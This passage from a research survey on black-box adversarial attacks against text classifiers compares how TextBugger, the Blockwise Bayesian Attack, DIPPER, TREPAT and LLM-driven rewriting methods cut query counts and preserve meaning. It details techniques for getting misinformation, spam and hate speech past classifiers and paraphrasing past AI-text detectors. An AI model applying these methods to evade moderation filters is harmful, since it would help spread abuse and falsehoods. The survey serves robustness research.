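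Checking only the text around each change avoids this dilution. Chiang and Lee report that TextFooler and BAE compare only the changed word and seven words on each side with the original, however long the full text is. They found that comparing whole texts gave even higher similarity scores. But a 15-word window can't reveal a contradiction with something three paragraphs earlier.

Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that measuring similarity is an unsolved problem, especially for texts of several sentences. They tried two alternatives to BLEURT and found no clear winner. They suggest weighting the parts of the score differently for each kind of text. This would require studying which changes people find acceptable.

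### What a changed document must satisfy

These failures suggest four requirements for claiming that an altered paragraph or document still means the same.

A careful reader must give the altered document the same label as the original. Good scores on individual sentences don't guarantee this, because a small change to a verdict or a headline can change the label of the whole document. The label can also stay the same when some sentences change meaning, as the Aleppo article shows.

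Researchers have tested this requirement the most, but mainly on short texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues limited their texts to 50 words. Guo and colleagues had volunteers label full film reviews, but used only 50 originals. For news articles, the evidence is the 20 attacks that Przybyła and colleagues labelled themselves.

**Names, numbers and pronouns need to agree across sentences.** Suppose a report begins "A nurse and a surgeon gave evidence" and later says "The surgeon blamed the hospital". Replacing the first "surgeon" with "physician" barely changes that sentence, but the later sentence now seems to introduce a third person. Changing "400 jobs" to "300 jobs" in one place but not in another creates a contradiction that can't be found by comparing each sentence only with its original.

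Even changing a word's form can break its agreement with a later sentence. In one example from Morris and colleagues, the strict version of TextFooler fools BERT by changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films". If the next sentence began with "It", the pronoun would no longer agree with the noun.

None of the human studies described here separately measured consistency across sentences. The crowd workers who rated full IMDB and Yelp reviews could have noticed contradictions, but their single rating doesn't show whether they did.

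**The argument still follows.** Each step must support the same conclusion as before, in an order that makes sense. Changing a single connecting word can break this. In a sentence that Przybyła and colleagues present as a good adversarial example, BERT-Attack replaced "Despite the hysteria of the left" with "Given the hysteria of the left". This turns the hysteria from an obstacle to the conclusion into a reason for it.

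BODEGA's semantic score also ignores sentence order. If an attacker shuffled an article's sentences, the semantic score would stay the same because each sentence would still match its original, although the character score would fall sharply. Word-level attacks don't change sentence order, so researchers studying them had little reason to test for this. It matters more when an attack rewrites or moves whole sentences.

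**The worst sentence is good enough, as well as the average.** For a document with n sentences, let simᵢ be the similarity between sentence i and its altered version. The attack should then satisfy

(sim₁ + sim₂ + … + simₙ) / n ≥ a and min(sim₁, sim₂, …, simₙ) ≥ b

For instance, if a = 0.95 and b = 0.7, the article with one ruined sentence passes the first condition with a score of 0.977 but fails the second with a score of 0.3.

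Under the minimum, one scoring error is enough to reject a document, which becomes more likely as texts get longer. If the similarity model wrongly scores 1% of acceptable edits below b, and the attack edits 30 sentences, 26% of the acceptable documents will fail. A person would need to look at the lowest-scoring sentences before rejecting a document. The method also needs matching pairs of sentences, which don't exist if a rewrite merges two sentences or splits one.

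BODEGA reports only the average. Hauser and colleagues have come closest to testing the minimum by estimating how often every replacement in a text is acceptable, but they judged single words in short texts and used a formula to derive the result for whole attacks.

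## Ranking sentences and dividing a long text into blocks

Most of the words that an attack tests in a long text do not matter. An attacker who could tell early which parts hold the evidence for the label could skip the rest. Several attacks try to do this while still editing single words.

### Sentences first, then words

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, reason that most sentences in a review describe facts and only a few carry the opinion. Their score-based attack looks for those sentences before it ranks any words:

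1. It sends each sentence to the victim on its own and records the victim's probability for the label of the whole text.
2. It discards the sentences that the victim labels differently from the whole text, and sorts the others by that probability.
3. It takes the top sentence, ranks its words by deletion and edits them from most to least important. If the answer still hasn't changed, it moves on to the next sentence.

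For each word, TextBugger tries five edits and keeps the one that lowers the victim model's score most. Four misspell the word, for instance by putting a space inside it or writing "fo0lish" for "foolish". The fifth replaces it with a word that has a similar word vector.

Take an invented review of 30 sentences with 20 words each. Ranking all 600 words by deletion takes 601 queries, including one for the original text. TextBugger uses one query for the original and 30 for the sentences. If editing the top three sentences is enough, it ranks only 60 words, for a total of 91 queries. For n sentences of w words each, of which the attack has to open k, the ranking takes

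1 + n + k × w

queries. The attack then tries its edits, which cost extra with either ranking. If the evidence is spread so evenly that TextBugger has to open all 30 sentences, the ranking takes 631 queries, slightly more than testing every word from the start.

Ranking sentences takes a number of queries that grows about linearly with text length, because a text twice as long has about twice as many sentences to score. The paper therefore understates the growth in queries when it calls the attack's complexity "sub-linear to the text length". But with 20-word sentences, the number of queries grows at only a twentieth of the rate it would if the attack ranked every word.

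Scoring sentences separately also helps when two sentences make the same point, because each still scores highly. But some sentences mean little in isolation. In fact-checking, for example, the label depends on both the claim and the evidence.

Jinfeng Li and colleagues measured the time per text in seconds, not the number of queries. Their table compares TextBugger with DeepWordBug on four commercial sentiment services. They counted an average of 32 words in MR texts and 216 in IMDB reviews.

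| Service | MR: DeepWordBug | MR: TextBugger | IMDB: DeepWordBug | IMDB: TextBugger | IMDB: TextBugger's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 35 s | 14 s | 267 s | 33 s | 70.1% |
| IBM Watson | 150 s | 44 s | 691 s | 99 s | 97.1% |
| Microsoft Azure | 44 s | 12 s | 182 s | 23 s | 100% |
| Amazon AWS | 40 s | 3 s | 44 s | 5 s | 100% |

IMDB reviews are nearly seven times as long as MR texts, but attacking them took TextBugger only 1.4 to 2.4 times as long on these services. On the other six services and models in the study, it took 1.8 to 6.4 times as long. DeepWordBug spends nearly all its queries on ranking, so TextBugger's shorter times suggest that it didn't test most words. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking sentences, though, because the two attacks also choose their edits differently.

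The researchers also tested how document length affected the attack on Google Cloud, IBM Watson and Azure, using texts of up to 200 words. Length had little effect on the success rate, but on Google Cloud and IBM Watson the attack shifted the victim's confidence less in longer texts. The running time rose with length on Google Cloud and Azure. On IBM Watson it rose only up to about 60 words and then fluctuated. Jinfeng Li and colleagues attribute this to the total length of the edited sentences, which grew sharply in texts of up to 60 words and hardly at all beyond that. The attack should behave this way if a few sentences determine the label, however long the review is. Since most of the edits were misspellings, the success rates may not carry over to synonym attacks.

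### Getting the ranking from somewhere else

An attacker can also reduce the number of queries by getting some or all of the word ranking without asking the victim. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, combine two scores for each word:

scoreᵢ = αᵢ × Pᵢ

The first, αᵢ, comes from an attention model, a classifier whose internal weights show how much it relies on each word. The attacker trains this model on a different dataset from the victim's, such as Yelp reviews for an attack on an IMDB classifier. The model then produces the scores for a whole text in one pass, without any queries to the victim.

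The second, Pᵢ, estimates how much a synonym could lower the victim's score. Trying every synonym of every word would take far too many queries, so the attack uses locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts vectors into buckets so that similar vectors usually end up together. It puts each synonym into the text in turn, converts each resulting text into a vector u, and calculates one binary digit for each of five random vectors r:

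h(u) = 1 if r · u ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Texts with the same five digits share a bucket. The attack sends the victim model one text from each bucket and takes the largest fall in the score as Pᵢ. Two vectors at an angle θ get the same digit with probability 1 − θ/π, so two texts with a cosine similarity of 0.98 share all five digits about 72% of the time. The attack repeats the hashing 15 times and uses the round with the fewest buckets.

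This still takes at least one query for every word that has a permitted synonym. The reduction in queries is largest compared with particle swarm optimisation, which took 81,351 queries per IMDB review when attacking BERT, while this attack took 737. Among attacks that rank words first, the reduction is larger compared with PWWS, which tries every synonym during ranking, than with TextFooler. Using the same replacements as PWWS on IMDB, Maheshwary and colleagues reduced the queries from 1,584 to 563, while the success rate fell only from 97.5% to 96.4%. However, their attack changed 7.5% of the words, compared with 5.2% for PWWS. Replacing words in random order took even fewer queries, 508, but changed 13.3% of the words and succeeded on 90.5% of the reviews. Ranking by attention alone took 851 queries, which is hard to explain if that ranking doesn't query the victim model.

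Explain2Attack, by Hossam and colleagues, learns to rank words by training on other texts and does not query the victim model while ranking. During training, its ranking network, the selector, picks a fixed number of words from each text, and a second network predicts the label from those words.

The learned ranking should save about 215 queries on a 215-word IMDB review, but against BERT it saved only 107. The ranking was apparently less accurate, so the attack used some of the saved queries on extra replacements. It changed 22 words per review, compared with 18.7 for TextFooler. It saved even fewer queries against two older types of network. Against a convolutional network, it saved 40 queries on IMDB, 29 on 100-word Amazon reviews and 4 on 20-word MR sentences. Against a recurrent network, it saved 60, 23 and 3.

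In a follow-up, *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks Using Target Information*, Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021) trained the selector on the victim's outputs. Against the convolutional network on IMDB, this lowered the average number of queries from 403 to 346, but against the recurrent network the average rose from 440 to 653. Another version learned from the victim's outputs on 5,000 test reviews and saved about 20 queries per attack on the convolutional network, so the attacker would have to attack about 250 reviews to make up for the queries used in training.

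In *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, Li and Yang (2022) learn to rank words from the queries that the attack already sends, so they need no separate training queries. After attacking each text, they fit a logistic regression that predicts from the words of a query whether it fooled the victim model. The regression's coefficients are then used to rank the words of the next text. The attack also limits the synonyms it tries. It records the direction in word-vector space of the replacement that lowered the score most, and for the next word it tries only synonyms that lie in a similar direction.

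The table shows how these three methods changed the number of queries made to BERT. Each paper either ran TextFooler itself as a baseline or quoted results for it, so the reductions are more comparable across papers than the query counts.

| Ranking method | Test set | Average words | TextFooler | New method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and hashing | MultiNLI | 10 | 113 | 100 | 12% |
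| Attention and hashing | Yelp | 152 | 810 | 546 | 33% |
| Attention and hashing | IMDB | 215 | 1,130 | 750 | 34% |
| Explain2Attack | MR | 20 | 182 | 184 | −1% |
| Explain2Attack | IMDB | 215 | 981 | 874 | 11% |
| Learning from earlier queries | AG News | 43 | 357 | 188 | 47% |
| Learning from earlier queries | Yelp | 152 | 827 | 471 | 43% |
| Learning from earlier queries | IMDB | 215 | 1,134 | 404 | 64% |

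On IMDB, Li and Yang saved an average of 704 queries per text with the new ranking alone, more than three times the number needed to delete each word once. The learned ranking probably saves queries by trying fewer synonyms for words where no replacement helps. But these averages come from attacking 1,000 texts one after another, and someone who wants to get a single article past a filter has no earlier queries to learn from.

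A general-purpose language model can rank the words without further training. In *TF-Attack*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT sort the words of a text into five levels of importance. The attack then replaces words from the same level together instead of one at a time, and tries more candidate replacements for words in the higher levels.

Zelin Li and colleagues report running times rather than query counts. Against a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 trained for sentiment classification, TF-Attack took 123 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 1,126 for BERT-Attack. Against BERT, TF-Attack took 14 seconds and BERT-Attack took 29. TF-Attack's running time stayed roughly stable as the reviews got longer, while BERT-Attack's rose steeply. Replacing BERT-Attack's usual ranking with the five levels cut its running time by 70% and raised its success rate from 84.2% to 86.9%, so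 most of TF-Attack's speed advantage comes from the levels.

Besides replacing words, the full version of TF-Attack can also add typos and random strings or paraphrase a sentence. In one successful example, it turned "creation" into "crekation" and added a meaningless username at the end. These additions raised the success rate on IMDB by only about one percentage point.

### The Blockwise Bayesian Attack

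All the attacks so far rank the words of a sentence or text once and then follow that order. Lee and colleagues instead update their estimate of which words matter as results come in. Their attack, the Blockwise Bayesian Attack or BBA, uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good inputs to a function that is costly to evaluate. Here the function is

g(s) = the victim's highest score for a wrong label − its score for the correct label

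where s is an altered text. The attack succeeds when g(s) reaches zero.

BBA's surrogate model is a Gaussian process. It takes the results of past queries and gives a predicted value of g and a margin of uncertainty for any text the attacker has not yet tried. The prediction for a new text depends most on the past texts that resemble it, and a formula called the kernel defines that resemblance:

K(s, s′) = σ² × exp(−d₁/β₁) × exp(−d₂/β₂) × … × exp(−dₗ/βₗ)

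Here l is the number of words in the text, and dᵢ is 1 if s and s′ differ at position i and 0 otherwise. The constant σ² sets the overall scale. Each βᵢ determines how much a difference at position i matters, and the attack fits these values to the results so far.

For instance, suppose that σ² is 1, and that β is 0.5 at the position of "wonderful" and 10 at the position of "cinema". Two versions of a review that differ only at "cinema" have a similarity of e^(−0.1), or 0.90, so the surrogate predicts almost the same victim score for both. Two versions that differ only at "wonderful" have a similarity of e^(−2), or 0.14, so the score for one is of little use in predicting the score for the other. A small β therefore indicates an important word. However, the kernel treats all replacements at a position as equally different, so "marvellous" and "prodigious" are equally far from "wonderful".

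To choose the next query, BBA looks at texts that differ by one word from the best one so far and calculates the expected improvement of each:

EI(s) = the expected value of max(g(s) − g\*, 0)

where g\* is the best result so far. A text can score well because the surrogate predicts a high value or because the prediction is very uncertain. BBA sends four texts at a time and picks them to be different from one another. On AG News items, against a recurrent network, this succeeded on 83.2% with 86 queries, while simply taking the four highest-scoring texts succeeded on 74.3% with 127.

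When a text has hundreds of positions, the surrogate would need a very large number of results to make useful predictions. BBA therefore divides the text into blocks of m consecutive words and searches one block at a time, leaving the others unchanged. If C is the size of the largest candidate set, a block has at most Cᵐ versions, regardless of the text's length. Lee and colleagues set m to 40, so an average IMDB review of 243 words has seven blocks and a short sentence has only one.

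**Order of the blocks.** BBA first deletes each block in turn and measures how much g changes. This takes seven queries for the average IMDB review, compared with 243 for deleting each word in turn. BBA then works through the blocks from most to least important. If the attack has not succeeded after the last block, BBA starts again with a new order, ranking each block by the sum of 1/βᵢ over its positions.

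**Thinning the history.** Fitting a Gaussian process to n results takes time proportional to n³. When BBA returns to a block, it uses only results from earlier searches of that block, because the other queries left its words unchanged. If there are still too many, it picks one at random, then repeatedly adds the text that differs in the most words from the closest text already picked. This keeps the sample varied and stops the computing time per query from growing with the full history, but it doesn't reduce the number of queries.

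BBA first searches for a text that fools the victim, regardless of how many words it changes. To undo needless edits, it then looks within two word changes of that text for one that still fools the victim but is closer to the original. Each time it finds one, it starts again from there, and it stops after a fixed number of queries without progress. This clean-up can take more queries than the attack itself. On MR sentences, BBA needed 25 queries on average without it and 94 with it. Similarly, *SEP-Attack* (2026) changes more words than its limit allows, then puts the less important original words back until the text is within the limit.

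Lee and colleagues tested different block sizes only on proteins, which their attack treats as sequences of amino acids. With larger blocks, the attack succeeded in fewer queries but left more changes to clean up. Before the clean-up, blocks of two needed 186 queries and changed 3.5% of the sequence, while blocks of 80 needed 57 queries and changed 25.1%. With the clean-up included, blocks of ten needed the fewest queries, 272, compared with 428 for blocks of two and 403 for blocks of 80. The best size for text could be different.

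### Results on longer reviews

This table compares BBA with PWWS against BERT. Both attacks take their replacements from the same WordNet synonyms.

| Test set | Average words | Success: PWWS | Success: BBA | Words changed: PWWS | Words changed: BBA | Queries: PWWS | Queries: BBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 18 | 82.0% | 88.3% | 15.0% | 14.6% | 143 | 94 |
| AG News | 39 | 57.1% | 77.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 367 | 217 |
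| Yelp | 136 | 94.3% | 99.2% | 7.6% | 7.4% | 1,036 | 486 |
| IMDB | 243 | 97.6% | 99.6% | 4.5% | 4.1% | 1,672 | 449 |

IMDB texts are 13 times as long as MR texts. PWWS needs 12 times as many queries on IMDB as on MR, while BBA needs only 5 times as many. BBA needs fewer queries on IMDB than on the shorter Yelp reviews, probably because Lee and colleagues let the clean-up continue for 200 fruitless queries on Yelp but only 100 on IMDB.

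It is easy to use fewer queries than PWWS. With TextFooler's replacements, BBA reduced the number of queries from 712 to 339 on IMDB and from 461 to 319 on Yelp. With WordNet synonyms, it needed about a third fewer queries than attention and hashing, down from 557 to 372 on IMDB and from 389 to 271 on Yelp. BBA also succeeded slightly more often and changed slightly fewer words in each comparison, and it needs no attention model trained on other data.

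The difference in success rates was larger against a model that was harder to fool. On Yelp reviews, TextFooler's search fooled a larger version of BERT 68.8% of the time with 924 queries, while BBA fooled it 93.9% of the time with 548 queries. A search that can revisit its earlier choices seems most useful when the obvious replacements fail.

BBA's edits can still change a text's meaning. In one successful attack, two replacements turn "the best massage that I've ever had" into "the allright massaging that I've ever had", which removes most of the writer's praise.

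### What remains untested on documents

BBA needs the victim model's scores because the label alone gives the surrogate nothing to learn from until it changes. TextBugger, Explain2Attack and the attention-and-hashing attack also need scores.

Dividing a text into blocks also hides connections between distant sentences. If "wonderful" is in the first block and "superb" is in the last, deleting either block may have little effect, so both blocks can be ranked low. BBA may still find both replacements, since it keeps any edit that raises g, but it can't choose them together. It also doesn't check whether a new name or noun in one block matches how another block refers to the same person or thing. A block can also end mid-sentence, because BBA counts words and ignores punctuation.

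None of these attacks has been shown to work on texts of several thousand words. TextBugger's length test went up to 200 words, and Maheshwary and colleagues tested Yelp reviews of about 10 to 250 words. Lee and colleagues included a 641-word review in a test of BBA's computing time, but their BERT victim model accepts at most 512 tokens. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) extends research on reducing the number of queries to newer victim models, including Llama 3, but it too reports results on IMDB reviews.

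BBA would need 125 queries to rank the blocks of a 5,000-word report, compared with 5,000 to test every word. With ten candidates per word, it could then use up to 360 queries on each block it searched, or 1,800 for five blocks. It might have to search more than five if the report repeated its main point in every chapter.

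## Rewriting passages with a language model

The Blockwise Bayesian Attack divides a text into blocks, but it must still query the victim model to rank them before it tries any replacements. A language model can instead propose complete rewordings of phrases and sentences, so every query tests a text that might already fool the victim. Paraphrasing attacks have had this advantage since 2018, but the early ones failed badly on documents.

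### Why whole-text paraphrase failed

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, built SCPN, a network that rewrites a sentence to fit a chosen grammatical structure. They trained it on more than 50 million sentence pairs, each with an English sentence and an English machine translation of its Czech counterpart. To attack a classifier, they used SCPN to rewrite a sentence in ten common structures and checked whether any rewrite changed the classifier's answer. The method doesn't use the classifier's scores or learn from its answers.

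SCPN is unreliable even on single sentences. Crowd workers judged 62% of its outputs to be grammatical paraphrases, 19% to be ungrammatical paraphrases and 18% not to be paraphrases at all. Some target structures don't suit the sentence, and one of them turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "look at the time the thief comes". If 18% of outputs aren't paraphrases, rewriting a 30-sentence article one sentence at a time would change the meaning of five or six sentences.

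In BODEGA, Przybyła and colleagues gave SCPN the whole text. These are the averages over their four victim models:

| Task | Average words | Answers changed | Semantic score | Character score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 54% | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 66% | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Rumours | 320 | 41% | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| News | 709 | 82% | 0.09 | 0.02 |

SCPN changed the answer on 82% of the news articles with only 12 queries each, but kept almost none of their meaning. It apparently reduced each article to a single sentence, the kind of text it was trained on. When an output is much shorter than the original, the character score is roughly the ratio of their lengths, because most of the edits are deletions. A score of 0.02 on a 709-word article therefore suggests an output of about 14 words.

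The 82% is also less impressive than it looks. An attack that replaced every article with an unrelated sentence might change a two-label classifier's answer about half the time in one try, and SCPN had around ten tries per article.

Another reason local edits did better than paraphrasing the whole text, according to Przybyła and colleagues, is that they provide many more candidates to test. A few dozen small edits can be combined in thousands of ways, while ten paraphrases provide only ten candidates.

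### Paraphrasing with the surrounding text in view

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduces DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model that paraphrases longer passages. It was trained on novels that several people had translated into English. Two translators of the same paragraph choose different words, and they may also split or merge sentences differently.

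To make a training example, the researchers matched the sentences of two translations of the same text and removed a run of sentences from a paragraph of the first. They gave the model the rest of that paragraph and the corresponding sentences from the second translation in shuffled order, and trained it to reproduce the missing sentences. This taught the model to reorder sentences and to write text that fits what comes before and after. Two settings control how many words it changes and how much it reorders.

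DIPPER paraphrases long texts three sentences at a time, using the text it has already rewritten as context. To test whether context helps, Krishna and colleagues trained a second version without it and compared the perplexity of the two versions' outputs under GPT-3.5. The version with context had lower perplexity in 58% of cases when the changes were light and in 71% when they were heavy. Paraphrasing three sentences at a time also beat paraphrasing one at a time in 71% to 83% of cases.

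DIPPER is a paraphrasing model built to test programs that detect AI-written text. One of these programs, DetectGPT, detected 70.3% of passages written by GPT-2, but only 4.6% after DIPPER had paraphrased them heavily. DIPPER paraphrased each passage of about 300 tokens once, without querying the detector.

Changing a passage's meaning is less of a problem when the task is to detect machine-written text than it is in the BODEGA tasks. A passage that DIPPER has rewritten is still machine-written even if its meaning has changed, so the correct label stays the same. If the task is to recognise a false claim, a careless paraphrase can change the correct label as well as the victim model's answer.

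Krishna and colleagues checked whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning, using a model that compares the average word vectors of two passages. Between 88% and 99% of the paraphrases of Wikipedia-style text scored higher than a typical pair of human translations. But an average of word vectors ignores word order, so this check can't detect whether reordering has damaged an argument. The researchers also warn that repeatedly paraphrasing a passage makes its meaning drift too far.

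### How TREPAT breaks a rewrite into small edits

TREPAT, which Przybyła and colleagues designed for attacks with few queries, uses a language model to suggest changes but doesn't have to accept a whole paraphrase. It works in four stages:

1. **Splitting.** It divides the text at line breaks and sentence ends, and divides long sentences further at punctuation marks. In early tests, small language models often left out important parts of long sentences, while pieces of fewer than 60 characters gave them too little context.
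2. **Rephrasing.** A language model writes several versions of each fragment.
3. **Finding the edits.** TREPAT compares each version with the original fragment and separates the differences into individual changes.
4. **Combining.** It applies the changes to the full text in different combinations until the victim's answer changes.

The paper illustrates the third stage with the sentence "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent." A language model rewrites it as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease." TREPAT finds the differences with the Wagner–Fischer algorithm, which calculates edit distance. Here the units are words and punctuation marks instead of characters. Let D(i, j) be the smallest number of edits that turns the first i words of the original into the first j words of the new version. Then

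D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c ]

where c is 0 if word i of the original and word j of the new version are the same, and 1 if they differ. The three options are to delete a word, add one, or keep or replace one. The algorithm fills in a table of these values, then traces the cheapest path back through it to recover the edits.

For the food-prices sentence, the distance is six. TREPAT joins neighbouring edits, which leaves three changes:

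- "rise of" becomes "surge in"
- "is resulting in" becomes "has caused"
- "discontent" becomes "unease"

The second change replaces three words with two, which BERT-Attack couldn't do in one step. TREPAT discards changes that only add or only delete words, because these often come from text that the language model moved within the fragment. It also discards changes that affect more than two thirds of a fragment or a third of the whole text.

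Three changes to a sentence can be combined to give seven altered versions. A 30-sentence article with three changes per sentence has 90 changes and 4,005 ways to combine two of them, so TREPAT uses beam search. It keeps the five texts that lower the victim's score most and tries adding further changes to each that don't overlap with earlier ones. If no changes are left, the language model rephrases the best text so far and the search continues from there.

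TREPAT does not rank the words, so even its first altered text might succeed. A simpler version skips the last two stages and uses the language model's rephrasings unchanged.

Using a larger model to rewrite passages didn't reliably improve the attack. Przybyła and colleagues tried six open models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and the results differed little. On news articles, the smallest model gave the highest BODEGA score, 0.17, compared with 0.14 for the largest. The researchers chose OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, because its developers had published more about how they made it.

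### Fifty queries per text

The main test allowed 50 queries per text. This table shows how often each attack changed BERT's answer:

| Attack | Propaganda (24 words) | Fact-checking (41 words) | Rumours (320 words) | News (709 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 34.6% | 30.9% | 5.3% | 0% |
| BERT-Attack, random word order | 34.6% | 16.8% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| BeamAttack | 24.0% | 10.1% | 3.6% | 0% |
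| TREPAT, simple | 56.3% | 64.4% | 17.1% | 30.0% |
| TREPAT, full | 38.7% | 44.4% | 14.2% | 18.5% |

BERT-Attack and BeamAttack never succeeded on a news article because they ran out of queries while ranking the words, so their failure is little evidence of whether their edits would have worked. When BERT-Attack skipped the ranking and edited words in random order, it changed the answer on 11.0% of the articles.

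The simple version of TREPAT changes more answers than the full version because it changes more text. This badly damages the meaning of propaganda sentences, where its semantic score is 0.54, compared with 0.71 for the full version. On news articles the gap is small (0.90 compared with 0.94) because the score averages over all the sentences.

TREPAT's lead on news articles also depends on the victim:

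| Attack on news articles | Recurrent network | BERT | Gemma, 2 billion | Gemma, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack, random word order | 15.3% | 11.0% | 27.8% | 20.0% |
| TREPAT, simple | 43.3% | 30.0% | 22.5% | 23.3% |
| TREPAT, full | 20.8% | 18.5% | 15.0% | 12.8% |

Swapping words in random order changed more of the smaller Gemma's answers than either version of TREPAT did. With the larger Gemma, it changed more answers than the full version and almost as many as the simple one. A large part of TREPAT's advantage over ordinary BERT-Attack on long texts therefore comes from skipping the word-ranking step, which a word-level attack can also skip.

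By BODEGA score, one version of TREPAT was best or tied for best in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and victim. On news articles, this result depends heavily on the semantic score, which was about 0.67 for random-order BERT-Attack. The edits alone can hardly explain such a low score. BERT-Attack changed about 0.6% of the characters in the articles that fooled BERT, or perhaps five words in each. Even if each of those words had reduced a different sentence's score to zero, a 30-sentence article would still average 0.83. Some of the gap may come from how the program matches or scores sentences, so human judgements are better evidence here.

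TREPAT loses its advantage when the attacker can send more queries. Przybyła and colleagues repeated the test with limits of 10, 50, 100 and 250 queries, averaging the BODEGA score over all tasks and victim models. Both versions of TREPAT led up to 100 queries, but BeamAttack led at 250. Its lead probably comes from the shorter texts, because 250 queries are still too few to test every word that the victim models process in an average news article.

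TREPAT also needs the victim's probability to choose which texts to keep, so a label-only attacker couldn't use it as it stands.

*Advancing text adversarial example generation using large language models* describes a score-based attack that makes the two kinds of change in the opposite order. Madrueño, Fernández-Isabel and colleagues (2025) have a language model paraphrase the text first, then edit the words that affect the prediction most. On single-sentence and full-length reviews, they report fooling the victim models 29% to 85% more often than the best earlier methods they compared, while preserving the meaning about equally well.

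### Which rewrites people preferred

Przybyła and colleagues also had two linguists compare TREPAT with the best rival attack for each task and victim. The linguists saw the original text and two altered versions, without knowing which attack had produced which. They chose the version that preserved the meaning better and the one that sounded more natural. The table shows how often they preferred TREPAT when they had a preference:

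| Task | Texts compared | Better at preserving meaning | More natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 165 | 64% | 53% |
| Fact-checking | 100 | 66% | 40% |
| Rumours | 41 | 69% | 52% |
| News | 44 | 75% | 59% |

TREPAT's advantage in meaning is clear, and it was largest on the longest texts. For news articles, the rival was always random-order BERT-Attack, the only other attack that had succeeded. The evidence on naturalness is weak. The 59% for news appears to come from 19 judgements against 13, and when both linguists made a choice about the same text, they agreed on naturalness only 63% of the time. (Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.)

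A preference for one version also doesn't show that it was good enough. In one propaganda text, TREPAT changed the legendary horse Sleipnir's "eight legs" to "eight hooves!", while BERT-Attack gave it six legs. TREPAT's version wins the comparison because it preserves the number, but it is still odd.

Some of TREPAT's mistakes come from the way it breaks a rewrite into smaller edits. In a fact-checking example, a film described as "an american 1986 film" became "an american 1986 american movie". The language model may well have written "a 1986 american movie", which is a good paraphrase. Producing it requires removing the first "american" and replacing "film" with "american movie". If TREPAT makes only the second change, "american" appears twice. Small edits usually do less damage than a full rewrite, but some make sense only when applied together.

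Omissions are more serious. One text pairs the claim that the American football player Colin Kaepernick starts for the San Francisco 49ers with evidence that the team selected him in the 2011 draft. TREPAT removed the team's name from the evidence and repeated that he "was selected by the 2011 nfl draft". The paper presents this as an example of repetition, but the evidence no longer mentions the team named in the claim, so a change in the victim model's answer may be justified.

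The language models also replaced crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms. Sensitive topics are common in misinformation, and TREPAT's filter discarded many of these suggestions because they strayed too far from the original.

### Rewriting without scores

*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) presents two label-only attacks in which language models revise a text over several rounds. In the simpler one, StaDec, a model rewrites the text and then gets feedback on whether the rewrite fooled the victim and was similar enough to the original. In DyDec, one model suggests reasons for the victim's answer, a second turns them into instructions, and a third writes the text. In both attacks, another model rates the similarity from 1 to 10, and the revisions stop after eight rounds of feedback.

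The victim models were GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, each given an instruction but no further training. The researchers sampled 100 to 300 texts per task and attacked only those that the victim model had classified correctly. The texts were generally short, and included text messages, tweets and single political statements.

| Task | Llama 3: StaDec | Llama 3: DyDec | GPT-4o: StaDec | GPT-4o: DyDec |
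|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 74.0% | 63.5% | 25.3% | 51.5% |
| Other spam | 75.4% | 61.3% | 44.1% | 47.4% |
| Hate speech | 89.7% | 98.9% | 92.0% | 96.8% |
| Toxic comments | 60.0% | 86.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| False political statements | 100% | 100% | 63.1% | 65.5% |

PromptAttack, an earlier method, asks a language model for typos, synonyms or paraphrases without this kind of feedback. It succeeded on at most 1.2% of the texts in any of these tests. The new attacks are also cheap with GPT-4o, at about 1.5 cents per text for StaDec and about 7 cents for DyDec.

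The highest success rates are the hardest to interpret, because the rewrites often removed the abuse the classifier was meant to detect. Sultana and colleagues report that their altered hate speech and toxic comments seemed less aggressive than the originals. In one example, the rewrite of a tweet that insulted a woman and rated her out of ten kept the rating but dropped the insult. A classifier that no longer labels the tweet hateful may be correct. The same problem affects the paper's finding that DyDec's texts also fooled other classifiers, including 100% of those for hate speech, because any good classifier should accept a text that is no longer abusive.

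Rewriting a false statement can also change what it claims. One original statement said that a congressman was responsible for a federal loan guarantee to a failed solar company. In the rewrite, he "supported" the guarantee, which could be true even though the original claim is false. For other statements, the attacking model wrote fictional scenarios, and the similarity model still gave these rewrites high scores.

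StaDec's lead over DyDec on Llama 3's spam tests has a similar explanation. Many of StaDec's successful texts were much shorter than the originals and contained only fragments of them, but Llama 3 rated them as similar. Spam rewrites also tended to replace links and telephone numbers with placeholders, although a spammer could put the originals back.

A language model can still be a better judge of meaning than a sentence encoder. Sultana and colleagues compared a sentence calling a project "a complete success" with one calling it "a complete failure". The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, gave the pair a similarity of 0.82, while GPT-4o gave it 1 out of 10. But an attack succeeds only when the judge approves the rewrite, so a rewrite that changes the meaning can count as a success if the judge wrongly approves it. The success rate also depends on the similarity required.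 Raising it from 5 to 7 reduced DyDec's success on Llama 3's spam messages from 62.9% to 40.6%.

### Ten queries against fact-checking systems

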